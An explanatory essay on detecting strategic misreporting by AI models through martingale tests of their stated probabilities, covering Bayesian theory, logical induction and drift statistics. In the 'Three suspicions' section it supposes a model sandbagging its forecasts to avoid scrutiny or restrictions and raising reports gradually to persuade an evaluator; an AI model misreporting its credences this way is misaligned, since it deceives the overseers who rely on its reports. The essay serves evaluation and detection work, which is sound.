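# Predictable drift in an AI's stated probabilities as a sign of strategic misreporting

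## Why should an honest reporter's probabilities not move predictably?

A forecaster might give an event a 40% chance on Monday and, after a week of news, 55% on Friday. Under probability theory, a coherent forecaster can expect the number to change but cannot expect it to rise or fall on average, because anything foreseeable should already be included in today's number. Economists have used this rule to test whether people handle evidence rationally, and in 2025 researchers applied it to large language models. A model whose probabilities drift predictably may simply be reasoning badly, or it may be stating numbers it does not believe. If an evaluator could detect such misreporting from the numbers alone, they would not have to wait for the outcomes.

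Suppose an evaluator asks an AI model every Monday how likely a certain AI system is to pass a demanding programming test at the end of the quarter. The model answers 20% in the first week, then 24%, 27%, 31%, 36% and 40%. It gives a sensible reason for each answer, and none looks odd on its own. But by the fourth week, the evaluator can guess that the fifth answer will be higher.

The probability the model states each Monday is its *report*, and the difference between one report and the next is a *revision*. Its *credence* is the probability it actually assigns to the system passing. *Resolution* comes on the day of the test, when everyone learns whether the system passed. *Strategic misreporting* means stating a probability other than one's credence because of the effect the statement will have. If the model's credence was 40% all along but it started by reporting 20% because of how the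 evaluator would react, the whole rise in its reports is due to misreporting.

Researchers have not settled whether a language model has credences in the way a person does. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) uses "belief" loosely for what a model expresses in its output, and treats a model's internal belief as an open research problem. An evaluator likewise sees only the model's reports and has to infer any credence behind them.

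Two common ways to grade reported probabilities, calibration and the Brier score, require known outcomes. A reporter has good *calibration* if the events it gives 70% happen 70% of the time. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 0.40 that a system will pass scores 0.36 if it passes and 0.16 if it fails, and lower scores are better. An evaluator can look for predictable movement earlier, while the question is still open.

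### One piece of evidence

Let H stand for "the system will pass" and E for "a study due next week comes out favourable". The study will either come out favourable or not, so the probability of H splits into the part where E is true and the part where it is false. This is the law of total probability:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The term P(H | E) is the probability of passing given that the study is favourable. A reporter who updates by the standard rule, known as conditioning, will adopt exactly that number if the study is favourable and P(H | not E) if it is not. So the right-hand side is the average of next week's possible credences, each weighted by how likely the reporter now thinks it is, and this average equals today's credence, on the left-hand side.

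For example, a reporter's credence that a system will pass might be 0.40 today. A coming study will be favourable with probability 0.8 if the system is going to pass and 0.3 if it is not. In 100 such cases, we would expect 40 passes, 32 of them after a favourable study, and 60 failures, 18 of them after a favourable study. A favourable result should therefore raise the credence to 32/50, or 0.64. Only 8 of the 50 unfavourable studies would come before a pass, so an unfavourable result should lower it to 0.16. The two results are equally likely, so the expected credence after the study is the average of 0.64 and 0.16, which is 0.40, the same as today's.

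The reporter can be quite sure that next week's number will be 24 points higher or lower than today's, but cannot have a reason to expect a rise on average. Yudkowsky (2007) named this rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. Probability textbooks call the underlying fact the law of iterated expectations.

The two possible moves need not be equally likely. Suppose a reporter's credence that a system will pass is 0.90, and a study will come out favourable with probability 0.95 if the system will pass and 0.45 if it will not. The study has a 0.9 chance of raising the credence to 0.95 and a 0.1 chance of lowering it to 0.45, so the likely 5-point gain exactly offsets the unlikely 45-point loss on average. An honest reporter may therefore correctly say "my number will probably go up next week", provided that the unlikely fall is large enough to offset the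 likely rise. One series cannot show whether the six rising answers about the programming test were honest, because they could be if every week carried a small chance of a large fall that never happened.

Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with a witch trial. In 1631, Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned women, described how accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of witchcraft, reasoning that witches pretend to be good. Two possible findings cannot both raise a probability, because today's probability must equal the weighted average of the probabilities that would follow them. An AI model makes the accusers' mistake if it would raise its forecast after a good study because the system is evidently capable, and also after a bad one because the developers will now fix the faults, but a reader who sees only one of these updates will find nothing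 wrong with it.

### From one revision to a series

The same reasoning applies every Monday. Write p₀ for the first report, p₁ for the next, and so on. For a reporter who states its credences and updates coherently, at every date t,

E[pₜ₊₁ | what the reporter knows at t] = pₜ

where E means the expected value, the average weighted by probability. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. The term also covers a gambler's fortune in a run of fair games, where the expected fortune after the next bet is always the present one. *Predictable drift* is the failure of the property: revisions whose direction or size someone could forecast from information available before they are made.

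*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives an example in which two fair coins are tossed in turn and an observer estimates the probability that both will land heads. The estimate starts at 25%. The first toss moves it to 50% if the coin lands heads and to 0% if it lands tails, and the average of those is 25%. From 50%, the second toss moves it to 100% or 0%, which average 50%. An observer who sees heads and then tails rationally moves from 25% to 50% to 0%. At no point could the observer have predicted whether the next estimate would be higher or lower on average.

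If each week's report equals what the reporter then expects to report the following week, today's report equals the expected report at any later date. No rule based on the history so far, such as "it rose last week" or "it is above one half", can identify occasions when a martingale will rise on average.

These expectations are all the reporter's own. If it expects the kinds of evidence that do arrive, the equation also holds for the averages an outsider records over many questions. But an honest reporter with mistaken expectations about the evidence can have probabilities that drift in the outsider's record, even though it never expected them to.

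We can count the resolution as the last report, which is 1 if the system passes the test and 0 if it fails. The expected value of something that can only be 1 or 0 is the probability that it is 1. The martingale condition alone therefore implies calibration. If reports form a martingale all the way to resolution, then among the questions on which the report once stood at 0.70, the average final value is 0.70, so 70% of them turn out true.

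The last step, from the final report to the test result, matters a lot, though. A reporter might answer 30% every week about tests that systems in fact pass 60% of the time. Its reports never change, so nobody can predict a revision, and they satisfy the martingale condition until test day, when the probability becomes 0% or 100% and rises by 30 points on average. Anyone who stops checking before the result is known will miss the fault.

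Calibration at each date does not guarantee a martingale either. Suppose a reporter learns the result of a coin toss on Monday and reports a 100% or 0% probability of heads, but by Tuesday has forgotten the result and reports 50%. Over many tosses, both days' reports are perfectly calibrated, yet Tuesday's revision is completely predictable from Monday's report. The martingale condition also requires the reporter to retain what it has learned.

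### Where the idea comes from, and why anyone should accept it

The statistician Michael Goldstein put the idea in terms of beliefs in his 1983 paper *The Prevision of a Prevision*. A prevision is the value someone expects an unknown quantity to have, and for an event it is the event's probability. Goldstein showed that someone's prevision today must equal their expectation today of the prevision they will hold later.

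The later paper *A Note on the Temporal Sure Preference Principle* (Troffaes and Goldstein, 2013) reaches the same conclusion from a modest-looking premise: if you are sure that you will prefer one option to another at some future time, you should not strictly prefer the other one now. Suppose a reporter is penalised by the squared error of its estimate (the Brier score again). Next Monday it will certainly think its Monday estimate is at least as good as any other number it could name then, so it should not prefer an alternative today. But if it expects Monday's estimate to be ten points too low on average, it would prefer "whatever I say on Monday, plus ten points" today, because that has a smaller expected penalty. This would violate the premise, so the expected error must be zero.

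This argument doesn't assume that the reporter updates by conditioning on an observation it could have listed in advance. This matters because a language model's probability may change after it reasons for longer, even without a new study. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) uses Brian Skyrms's term "black-box learning" for such changes, and includes the case of a person who is only going to think about a topic for a while. If the reporter can foresee how further thinking will change its probability, that is enough reason to change it now.

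In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a stricter condition called *reflection*. It requires that my current credence in an event, conditional on my future credence in it being r, also be r. Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes this as treating one's future self as an expert. Reflection demands more than Goldstein's average. For example, a reporter might expect to be at either 0.9 or 0.1 next month, with equal chances, but think that the event would deserve only 0.7 in the first case and as much as 0.3 in the second. Today's credence and the expected future credence are both 0.5, because the two errors cancel. Reflection still rules this case out, since the reporter regards both possible future numbers as too extreme. Huttegger shows that reflection, stated in this conditional form, is the martingale property.

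The best-known defence of the principle is a betting argument. Zollman and Dorst (2024), in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, describe a reporter who posts prices for tickets that pay $1 if an event happens. Each price is the reporter's credence, and a bookie may buy or sell at those prices both before and after some news. Suppose the reporter posts 0.40 today and is certain of posting 0.50 on Monday. The bookie buys a ticket for 40 cents, sells it back on Monday for 50, and keeps 10 cents whether or not the event happens. If the reporter only expects Monday's price to average 0.50, the bookie needs one more trade. The reporter should consider 50 cents a fair price for a contract that pays the value of Monday's price. The bookie sells the reporter that contract for 50 cents, buys the ticket for 40, and on Monday sells the ticket back and uses the proceeds to settle the contract. The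 bookie again keeps 10 cents, whatever Monday's price is. Because the loss is guaranteed and the bookie knows nothing that the reporter does not, neither bad luck nor missing information can explain it.

Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, thinks the guaranteed loss proves nothing, because a reporter who sees the Monday trade coming will refuse the first one. He adds that a sensible person should sometimes foresee a change of mind and reject it in advance, as when someone expects to feel sure after ten drinks that they can drive. Huttegger answers with a weaker claim, that the guaranteed loss shows the reporter has, by its own standards, put two values on the same thing. This leaves open whether today's number or Monday's is the faulty one. Huttegger also derives reflection without any betting, from the aim of minimising expected squared error, and *Reflection* (2017), a chapter of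 *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning*, derives it from the requirement that learning should never be expected to make one's decisions worse.

Maher's objection seems to defeat the claim that every foreseen revision is irrational, but it does much less damage to the use of drift as a warning sign. Maher proposes that to regard a coming change of mind as learning just is to satisfy reflection with respect to it. Suppose a man called Persi is about to toss a coin, can make it land as he likes, and will tell you the result if you ask. Asking him is learning. If he has no idea how it will land but is so persuasive that you would believe him anyway, you would come away just as certain and would have learned nothing. So a reporter who states 40% while expecting to state 50% next week either does not regard the coming change as learning or is not giving its best number now, and an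 evaluator would want to know about either.

### Three suspicions

To conclude that the model's gradually drifting answers about the programming test were dishonest, the evaluator has to show separately that the drift is not due to chance, that it breaks the rules of probability given what the model knew at the time, and that a motive explains it better than poor reasoning does.

A predictable upward drift could be a sign of *sandbagging*, which means deliberately showing or claiming less ability than one has. Suppose the model itself is the system being tested. A low forecast in the first weeks might help it avoid closer scrutiny or new restrictions. As the test approaches and partial results come in, a forecast of 20% becomes hard to defend, so the model raises its reported probability toward the credence it had from the start.

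Alternatively, the model may be choosing its numbers for their effect on the listener. An evaluator who thinks the chance is about 15% might dismiss a sudden report of 40%, but might accept a series of reports that starts near 15% and rises a few points each week. The model's credence could be 40% throughout, and it could be raising its stated number gradually to persuade the evaluator.

The reports might also be moving toward an answer preferred by a developer who hopes to launch the system, a user who has already voiced an opinion, or the model itself, if training has left it favouring one conclusion. This is harder to confirm as misreporting, because a preference can distort the credence as well as the report, and a model that has convinced itself of the preferred answer is reporting what it believes. Augenblick and Rabin mention motivated beliefs of this kind, which move toward a particular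 value, and suggest that a test built around that value would probably detect them better. The tester must first know which answer the reporter would like to reach.

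## When do an honest reporter's probabilities drift anyway?

The martingale condition rules out only drift that the reporter itself would expect, given its own information and probabilities. An evaluator has different information and may weigh the news differently, so it can sometimes predict the revisions of an honest reporter that has done nothing wrong.

### An observer who knows more, or disagrees

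Suppose the reporter's credence in a pass is 0.40 and will move to 0.64 after a favourable study or 0.16 after an unfavourable one. An evaluator has already run the test in private and knows that the system will pass. Given a pass, the study has a 0.8 chance of being favourable, so the evaluator expects the reporter's next credence to be 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.16, or 0.544. If the evaluator knew that the system would fail, the figure would be 0.304. The reporter doesn't know which case holds and gives them probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, so it expects its next credence to be 0.40 × 0.544 + 0.60 × 0.304, or 0.40, the same as its current one.

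Evidence tends to favour the truth, so anyone who knows the truth should expect an honest reporter's probabilities to move toward it. Selecting cases by their outcome reveals the same drift. If an evaluator looks back only at systems that passed, even honest forecasts of passing will have risen on average, so the rise alone doesn't show that the reporter had been understating the chances.

This also happens when the evaluator doesn't know the answer but has a different prior (credence before the evidence arrives) from the reporter. Suppose the evaluator's credence in a pass is 0.70, and the evaluator and the reporter agree about how reliable the study is. The evaluator gives a favourable result a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.65, and so expects the reporter to end up at 0.472 on average, a rise of about seven points toward the evaluator's view. If the study were certain to reveal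 the truth, the evaluator would expect the reporter's average to reach 0.70.

Agranov and Detkova (2025), in *How We Think Others Update Beliefs*, tested whether people predict one another in this way. They recruited 603 Americans online and asked them about twelve factual statements, such as one about what rhino horn is made of. About 200 of the participants predicted how an earlier participant's probability for a statement would change after that person received a clue. They knew the person's initial probability and that the clue was right either 65% or 90% of the time, but they did not see the clue.

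When a participant's own probability was within five points of the other person's, the average predicted change was close to zero for the weaker clue and about four points for the stronger. When the gap was larger, it averaged 39.8 points, and participants expected it to shrink to 27.3 points after the weaker clue and 24.8 after the stronger. Participants had the direction right, but the strength of the clue affected their predictions less than it would have under Bayesian updating.

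An evaluator who thinks a report is too low should expect it to rise. If it does, the evaluator was probably right about the system and has learned little about the reporter's honesty. A prediction counts against the reporter only if it rests on information the reporter also had. Such predictions should also hold up across many questions, since the evaluator's expectations may be wrong.

### Deadlines and missing cases

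Some honest reporters' probabilities fall almost every week. Suppose the question is whether a server will fail within the next ten weeks, and the reporter thinks the risk is the same each week. If the reporter starts at 0.40, the implied weekly risk is about 5%, since 0.95^10 is about 0.60. After one week without a failure, nine weeks of risk remain, and the probability falls to 0.369. After five such weeks it is 1 − 0.6^(5/10), or about 0.225, and after nine it is 0.05.

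This decline is easy to foresee, but the series is still a martingale. The server has a 0.225 chance of failing in the first five weeks, which would raise the credence to 1, and a 0.775 chance of surviving them, which would lower it to 0.225. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.40. Still, six servers in ten never fail, and the reports about them drop ten weeks in a row. If the evaluator instead asks whether the server will keep running, the honest reports start at 0.60 and rise after every week without a failure, much like the model's answers about the programming test.

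The balance holds only if the evaluator keeps the questions that ended early. Of 1,000 such servers, about 225 will have failed by the end of the fifth week. An evaluator who studies only open questions will see just the other 775, whose probabilities have all fallen from 0.40 to 0.225. If the evaluator includes the 225 failures and counts each as 1, the average is 0.40 again. The same distortion appears whenever the decision to keep a series depends on how its probability moved. For example, an archive that saves forecasts only once they pass 50% will over-represent forecasts that rose.

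An honest reporter's probabilities can also look wrong because the question changes between reports. Suppose the reporter is asked every Monday whether a server will fail "within the next ten weeks". Each Monday the question covers a new period, so the honest answer stays at 0.40 as long as the server is still running. An evaluator who had a fixed date in mind would wonder why the number doesn't fall. Or the organisers of the programming test might lower the pass mark halfway through the quarter. The reports before and after the change then refer to different events, and we should want the probability to jump.

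Forgetting can also produce drift, as it did for the reporter who had forgotten the result of a coin toss by Tuesday. A language model that starts each Monday in a new conversation has no access to last week's evidence unless the evaluator supplies it, so its report may move back toward what it would say with no evidence. Random noise in the recorded numbers can look similar.

### Honest reporters with mistaken expectations

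A reporter can be coherent and still be wrong about the world. Suppose it is right about how reliable the studies are but gives every system in some class a 0.40 chance of passing, when 70% of them pass. Over many systems, its average credence after one study will be 0.472. The evaluator with a credence of 0.70 expected the same figure, because the calculation is the same with the true frequency in place of the evaluator's credence. Further studies will move the average closer to 0.70.

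The honest reporter didn't expect this movement and applied Bayes' theorem correctly every time, but its first probability was too low. A dishonest reporter could leave the same record by stating 0.40 when it knew the right figure was 0.70, then raising its stated probability as evidence came in.

*Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that Bayesian probabilities are guaranteed to match frequencies over repeated samples only if the prior is correct. If an unknown quantity has a single fixed value, any prior that spreads its probability over several values is incorrect in this sense. Some false hypotheses will then often end up with high probabilities.

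Mistakes about the evidence can make the probabilities drift in more varied ways. Suppose the reporter's 0.40 is right, but it thinks there is an even chance that the researchers running a study would publish a favourable result whatever they found, when in fact they are honest. A favourable study now moves the reporter only to 0.48, while an unfavourable one still moves it to 0.16. The reporter expects a favourable result with probability 0.75, and 0.75 × 0.48 + 0.25 × 0.16 is 0.40, so it expects no drift. But the honest researchers produce favourable results only half the time, so the average credence in the evaluator's record falls to 0.32.

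*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) derives the possible patterns of drift for this kind of reporter on a yes-or-no question. Depending on what the reporter thinks an untrustworthy source would send, its probabilities may, on average, rise from every starting point, fall from every starting point, move toward some cutoff or move away from it. Movement away from a cutoff can look like *entrenchment*, in which a reporter's revisions tend to go further toward the side it already favours. Here the movement comes from distrust of the source, and the reporter need not be attached to either side.

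Statisticians use this sort of drift to check whether a model's assumptions are wrong. *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction* (2026) applies martingale tests for this purpose to programs that predict sequences, which nobody suspects of having a motive to misreport.

Reports of 0% and 100% can only move one way, so an observer can predict the direction of any revision. A coherent reporter who is truly certain never revises at all. In the experiment by Agranov and Detkova, about 22% of the initial probabilities for a typical statement were 0% or 100%. The experimenters offered people who had given such an answer a choice between $10 for sure and $11 if they were right. About three quarters took the bet, so they seem to have meant what they said. Yet participants who had been certain dropped to 63% confidence on average after a clue that pointed the other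 way, and to 92% even after a supporting clue.

### Thinking without new evidence

A reporter may also change its probability just by thinking more, without new evidence. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about how a hidden coin landed, which thinking can't resolve, from uncertainty about whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which calculation can.

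Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that follows from arithmetic alone, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and a coherent reporter must be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. In effect, a perfectly coherent reporter must know the result of every calculation before it gives its first answer.

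An honest reporter's probabilities can drift predictably if it hasn't worked out everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose someone asks whether a number chosen at random near one million is prime. About 7% of the numbers in that region are, so 7% is a sensible first answer. The reporter then tries small divisors. If 2 does not divide the number, the credence doubles to 14%, and if 3, 5 and 7 also fail, it rises to 22%, 27% and 32%. At each step, the possible rise is balanced by the chance that the divisor does divide the number, which would send the credence to zero. But a reporter that has never worked out how rare primes are might honestly start at 50%. Once it has done the division, its answers over many such numbers will average about 7%, a fall that anyone who knows a little number theory could have predicted.

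Whether we call that reporter irrational depends on how much calculation we expect before the first answer. Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise by treating probabilities as prices. Every day the reasoner posts a price for a share in each mathematical claim, which pays $1 if the claim is true. A slow process proves theorems one after another. Traders buy and sell at the posted prices, using any strategy that a computer can work out in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days). The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. This demands less than the classic betting arguments, where the bookie may have done any amount of calculation.

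They also show how to build one. Each day their algorithm merges a growing list of traders into a single trader, capping the losses of each and giving less weight to those further down the list. It then searches for prices at which the merged trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so its total gain never reaches $1. Such prices always exist because traders must respond smoothly to price changes.

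One of their theorems, "no expected net update", carries the martingale condition over to pure thought:

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)]

Here φₙ is the claim under study on day n, Pₙ is that day's price, m is a later day set by a simple rule such as m = 2n, and Eₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day n. ≈ means that the gap between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. A lasting gap would let a trader repeat the bookie's trick from the betting argument. Another theorem, on self-trust, is roughly that if the reasoner supposes it will one day give a claim more than 95%, it already gives the claim at least 95% on that supposition.

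All of this holds only in the long run. The theorem doesn't limit the gap for a particular claim on a particular day, and there is no general way to calculate how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function can take any provable claim and any confidence level below certainty and give a day after which the price will stay above that level. Such a function would let a computer decide which claims have proofs, which logicians have known to be impossible since the 1930s. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

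The theorem also concerns what the reasoner expects, but an evaluator has only a record, which a separate result covers. If an efficient rule picks out a series of claims, and the answer to each arrives before the next one comes up, the reasoner's average error on them goes to zero. If the answers arrive more slowly, the average error is only guaranteed to return close to zero from time to time, so an evaluator who looked in between could find a bias.

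*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) sets a requirement that is exact and applies at every stage, not only in the long run. It concerns a procedure that estimates the value of a mathematical expression from arguments about it. The procedure's estimate from a few arguments must equal its present estimate of what it would estimate after considering more. Suppose it has to estimate the sum of twenty digits far along in π and has calculated only the first, a 5. The other nineteen have an expected average of 4.5, so its estimate is 90.5. The average of its possible estimates after calculating the second digit should also be 90.5.

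For an evaluator, I would borrow the restriction on the traders.

A revision should count as predictable only if the rule that predicts it takes little enough computation for the reporter to have used it. If a model's quick estimates tend to rise by ten points when it reasons for longer, a model with access to its past answers could detect the pattern and add the ten points at the start. It cannot correct in advance for a revision that only a much longer calculation could predict. This distinction matters for methods like that of He and colleagues, which treat a model's chain of reasoning as a series of updates.

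### How little honest updating rules out

In the examples so far, we could see what the reporter expected, but an evaluator usually sees only the reports. In *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, Molavi (2021) finds that Bayesian updating implies almost nothing for an observer in that position.

Molavi imagines an analyst watching a large group of agents who start with the same probability, receive independent signals and update in the same way. The analyst sees every new probability exactly. These assumptions make it easier to catch the agents breaking the rules, but the analyst does not know which signals the agents thought they might receive or how likely they thought each one was.

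Suppose all the agents start at 50%. A quarter of them move to 80% and the rest become certain. The average is now 95%, and nobody has moved down. The agents could still be Bayesians if they had thought they might get a third signal, which none of them received, that would have moved them to 0%. Molavi gives probabilities that work: 0.3125 for the signal that leads to 80%, 0.25 for the one that leads to certainty, and 0.4375 for the third. The expected probability is then 0.3125 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.4375 × 0 = 0.5, the same as the starting probability, as the martingale condition requires. The accusers in the witch trials could offer the same defence if they could name a third finding that would have cleared the accused.

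The general theorem is just as permissive. When a question has finitely many possible answers, the reports fit Bayesian updating if and only if the average later belief gives zero probability to every answer the agents ruled out at the start. On a yes-or-no question, any starting probability strictly between 0 and 1 leaves both answers open, so every pattern of later probabilities fits Bayesian updating.

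The martingale condition holds again if the agents are right about how often each signal occurs. Molavi proves that their average later probability must then equal their starting probability, and that Bayesian updating implies nothing further. Shmaya and Yariv earlier studied an intermediate case in which agents may be wrong about the frequencies but not about which signals can occur. The starting probability must then lie between the lowest and highest later ones. That rules out the agents who all rose from 50%, but it allows 99 of 100 agents to rise if the other falls. He et al. cite Molavi for the view that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality, but the theorem supports this only for agents with correct beliefs about their signals.

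Molavi (2025) puts the condition more simply in *Misspecified Bayesianism*. It is enough for the starting belief to be a mixture of the average later belief and some other belief. In the example, 50% is a mixture of 95% and 0%. Molavi suspects that in many settings no one can test for Bayesian updating, because many rules that look irrational produce the same data as Bayesian updating with mistaken expectations.

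But an evaluator of an AI model has two advantages over Molavi's analyst. The evaluator can ask the model what probability it expects to report next Monday, on average, and compare the answer with today's report. If the two differ, the model is inconsistent, however often good or bad news actually arrives. The evaluator can also follow the model over many questions. A model that expects no change may be coherent even if its probabilities rise on question after question, but it must keep expecting bad news that doesn't come, and a reporter that learned from its record would have stopped after a few hundred resolved questions. A strategic reporter could also lie about its expectations, but it would then have to keep two sets of false numbers consistent with each other.

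## How is predictable drift measured?

An evaluator with a record of reports needs a number that should come out near zero if the reporter is coherent and has the right expectations about the news. The martingale condition provides many such numbers. The evaluator can take any quantity f calculated from the reports so far, multiply the next revision by it, and average the products over many revisions. Whatever the earlier reports were, the expected revision is zero, so the expected product is zero too:

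E[f(p₀, …, pₜ) × (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)] = 0

The common tests differ mainly in their choice of f. Setting f to 1 gives the average revision. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, set f to the previous revision, He et al. set it to the current report, and Augenblick and Rabin set it to the distance between the current report and one half. Each choice detects a different pattern of drift, so a reporter can pass one test and fail another.

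### Averages and slopes

The model that forecast the programming test answered 20%, 24%, 27%, 31%, 36% and 40%. Its revisions of 4, 3, 4, 5 and 4 points average 4, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The usual t-test divides the average by its standard error, 0.71/√5, which gives 12.6. With five observations, a value above 2.8 counts as significant.

Yet an honest reporter could produce this series half the time. Suppose that news in any week could rule out a pass. At 20%, a one-in-six chance of falling to zero balances a five-in-six chance of rising to 24%, and similar odds can explain each later step. The chance that no such news arrives in all five weeks is 0.20/0.40, or one half. The t-test goes wrong because it estimates the spread of the revisions from five weeks in which the large fall did not occur.

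The average revision also depends only on the first and last reports, so it is zero for a forecast that climbs from 20% to 70% and then returns to 20%. Its sign depends on how the question is worded. If the evaluator had asked whether the system would fail, the same model's average revision would have been −4 points.

Nordhaus looked for momentum instead. He called forecasts weakly efficient if their revisions and errors are uncorrelated with past revisions. Writing dₜ for the revision made at date t, the test fits the line

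dₜ = a + λdₜ₋₁ + error

where a is a constant and λ should be zero. A positive λ means that a rise tends to follow a rise, which economists usually read as smoothing, the habit of taking in news a little at a time. A negative λ means that revisions tend to reverse, which they usually read as overreaction, as Chang, de Bruijn and colleagues (2013) note.

This test misses a steady climb. In the model's series, the pairs of successive revisions are (4, 3), (3, 4), (4, 5) and (5, 4), and the slope λ through them is zero. The constant a accounts for the whole four-point rise, so an evaluator who looked only at λ would find nothing wrong.

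Four pairs are too few for a regression. Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considered how far one can pool series about different events. Averaging across reporters is riskier than pooling across events. Lahiri and Zhao (2020), in *The Nordhaus Test with Many Zeros*, found slightly negative slopes for individual economic forecasters but strongly positive ones for their average forecast. This can happen if half of a group hears some news this month and the other half next month. Each member revises once, but the group's average moves twice in the same direction. An evaluator who averages several models' answers before running the test could therefore find drift that none of the models has.

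He and colleagues ask whether the level of a report predicts its next revision. They fit the line

pₜ₊₁ − pₜ = β₀ + β₁pₜ + error

across many questions, and call the estimated slope the *Martingale Score*, M. It equals the covariance between the current report and the revision, divided by the variance of the current reports. For example, suppose that questions starting at 80% rise by 2 points on average and questions starting at 20% fall by 2. The difference of 4 points over a range of 60 gives an M of about 0.07. He and colleagues interpret a positive score as entrenchment. A negative score means that high reports tend to fall and low ones to rise, as they would after overreaction.

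The constant, β₀, can also make the slope misleading here. The slope is about +0.05 within the model's six answers, even though the reports started well below one half and moved toward it, which is the opposite of entrenchment. A positive slope shows entrenchment only if the fitted line predicts rises for high reports and falls for low ones, so the evaluator has to check β₀ as well as the slope.

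He and colleagues rejected a version that predicted only the direction of each revision, because it ignored size and its results looked random. It could also flag honest reporters whose probabilities usually rise a little but occasionally fall a lot, even though the average change is zero.

### Movement and uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin reason that a reporter that keeps revising its probability should be learning, and so growing more certain on average. They measure movement by the square of each revision and uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is the stated probability. This uncertainty is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

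Write p for today's report and q for next week's. Movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)]

= q² − 2pq + p² − p + p² + q − q²

= (2p − 1)(p − q)

The reporter knows p today, and the expected value of q is p, so the last line has an expected value of zero. Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty in any week, and adding up the weeks gives the same result for any period.

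In the earlier example of a favourable or unfavourable study, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Either result moves the credence by 0.24 from 0.40, so movement is 0.24² = 0.0576 in both cases. Uncertainty starts at 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 and falls by 0.0096 if the credence goes to 0.64, or by 0.1056 if it goes to 0.16. The two results are equally likely, so the average fall is also 0.0576.

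*Excess movement* is movement minus the fall in uncertainty. It is positive when reports tend to move toward one half and negative when they tend to move away from it. For the programming test, it works out as follows:

| Revision | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 24% | 0.0016 | −0.0224 | 0.0240 |
| 24% to 27% | 0.0009 | −0.0147 | 0.0156 |
| 27% to 31% | 0.0016 | −0.0168 | 0.0184 |
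| 31% to 36% | 0.0025 | −0.0165 | 0.0190 |
| 36% to 40% | 0.0016 | −0.0096 | 0.0112 |
| Total | 0.0082 | −0.0800 | 0.0882 |

The model became less certain as its stated probability moved, so the excess is positive, at +0.024. But if there really was a one-in-six chance that the probability would fall to zero in the first week, that fall would have had an excess of −0.12. Weighted by their chances, the two excesses average to zero.

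When there are many revisions, Augenblick and Rabin divide the average excess by its standard error and compare the result with a normal distribution. Rare large moves can make this comparison badly wrong, so they advise using the test only when the squared revisions add up to at least 3, a threshold they chose after simulations. The model's series contributes 0.0082, so the evaluator would need more than 360 like it. Augenblick and Rabin also report the ratio of total movement to the total fall in uncertainty, which should be about 1, so a ratio of 1.2 means 20% too much movement.

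A single series of probabilities can be strong evidence against a reporter if it moves a great deal. If the reporter is honest, the expected movement over a series that ends in resolution equals the starting uncertainty, which is 0.25 for a question that starts at 50%. Because movement is never negative, the chance that it reaches 5, or 20 times the expected amount, is at most 5%. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this cutoff can be lowered to about 2.07, and they suspect that the true figure is near 1.31. There is no corresponding cutoff for too little movement, because an honest forecast that a server will keep running may rise in tiny steps to the end.

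Excess movement also misses drift from exactly 50%, where the factor 2p − 1 is zero, so a reporter that always went from 50% to 75% would pass. The measure is closely related to the Martingale Score (M). If the average revision is zero, average excess movement equals −2 × M × the variance of the current reports, so the two have opposite signs.

Augenblick and Rabin compared the tests by simulating reporters with known faults. The reporters received a long run of signals, each right 75% of the time. The table gives the share of samples of 100 series in which each test detected the fault at the 5% level.

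| Fault | Average revision | Regression on the previous revision | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives new evidence too much weight | 3% | 14% | 62% |
| Gives new evidence too little weight | 8% | 14% | 63% |
| Partly forgets its earlier view | 3% | 24% | 70% |
| Exaggerates its earlier view | 10% | 87% | 100% |
| Starts at 60% when 50% is right | 52% | 6% | 6% |

Excess movement is by far the best measure for detecting poor reasoning, but it almost never detects a wrong starting point. A model that starts with a false probability and then corrects it as evidence comes in resembles the case in the last row, so an evaluator who suspects sandbagging should still use the plain average.

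### When noise looks like overreaction

These calculations assume that the model stated each probability itself. He et al. instead used a second language model, the judge, to estimate the first model's credence from its reasoning. The judge's estimates contain errors, which can look like overreaction by the first model. If that model's credence stays at 40% but the judge estimates it as 40%, then 46%, then 39%, the evaluator sees a jump followed by a retreat.

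Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, worked out how to remove this effect. They studied language models that choose which chemical or protein experiments to run next, and used a judge to read the models' beliefs about which ingredients belong in the best candidate. Let each reading bₜ be the true credence cₜ plus an error eₜ, where the errors have mean zero and variance σ² and are unrelated to one another.

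The revision bₜ₊₁ − bₜ contains −eₜ, and the Martingale Score compares it with bₜ, which contains +eₜ. For a coherent reporter, the slope in a large sample therefore settles at

−σ² / (Var(c) + σ²)

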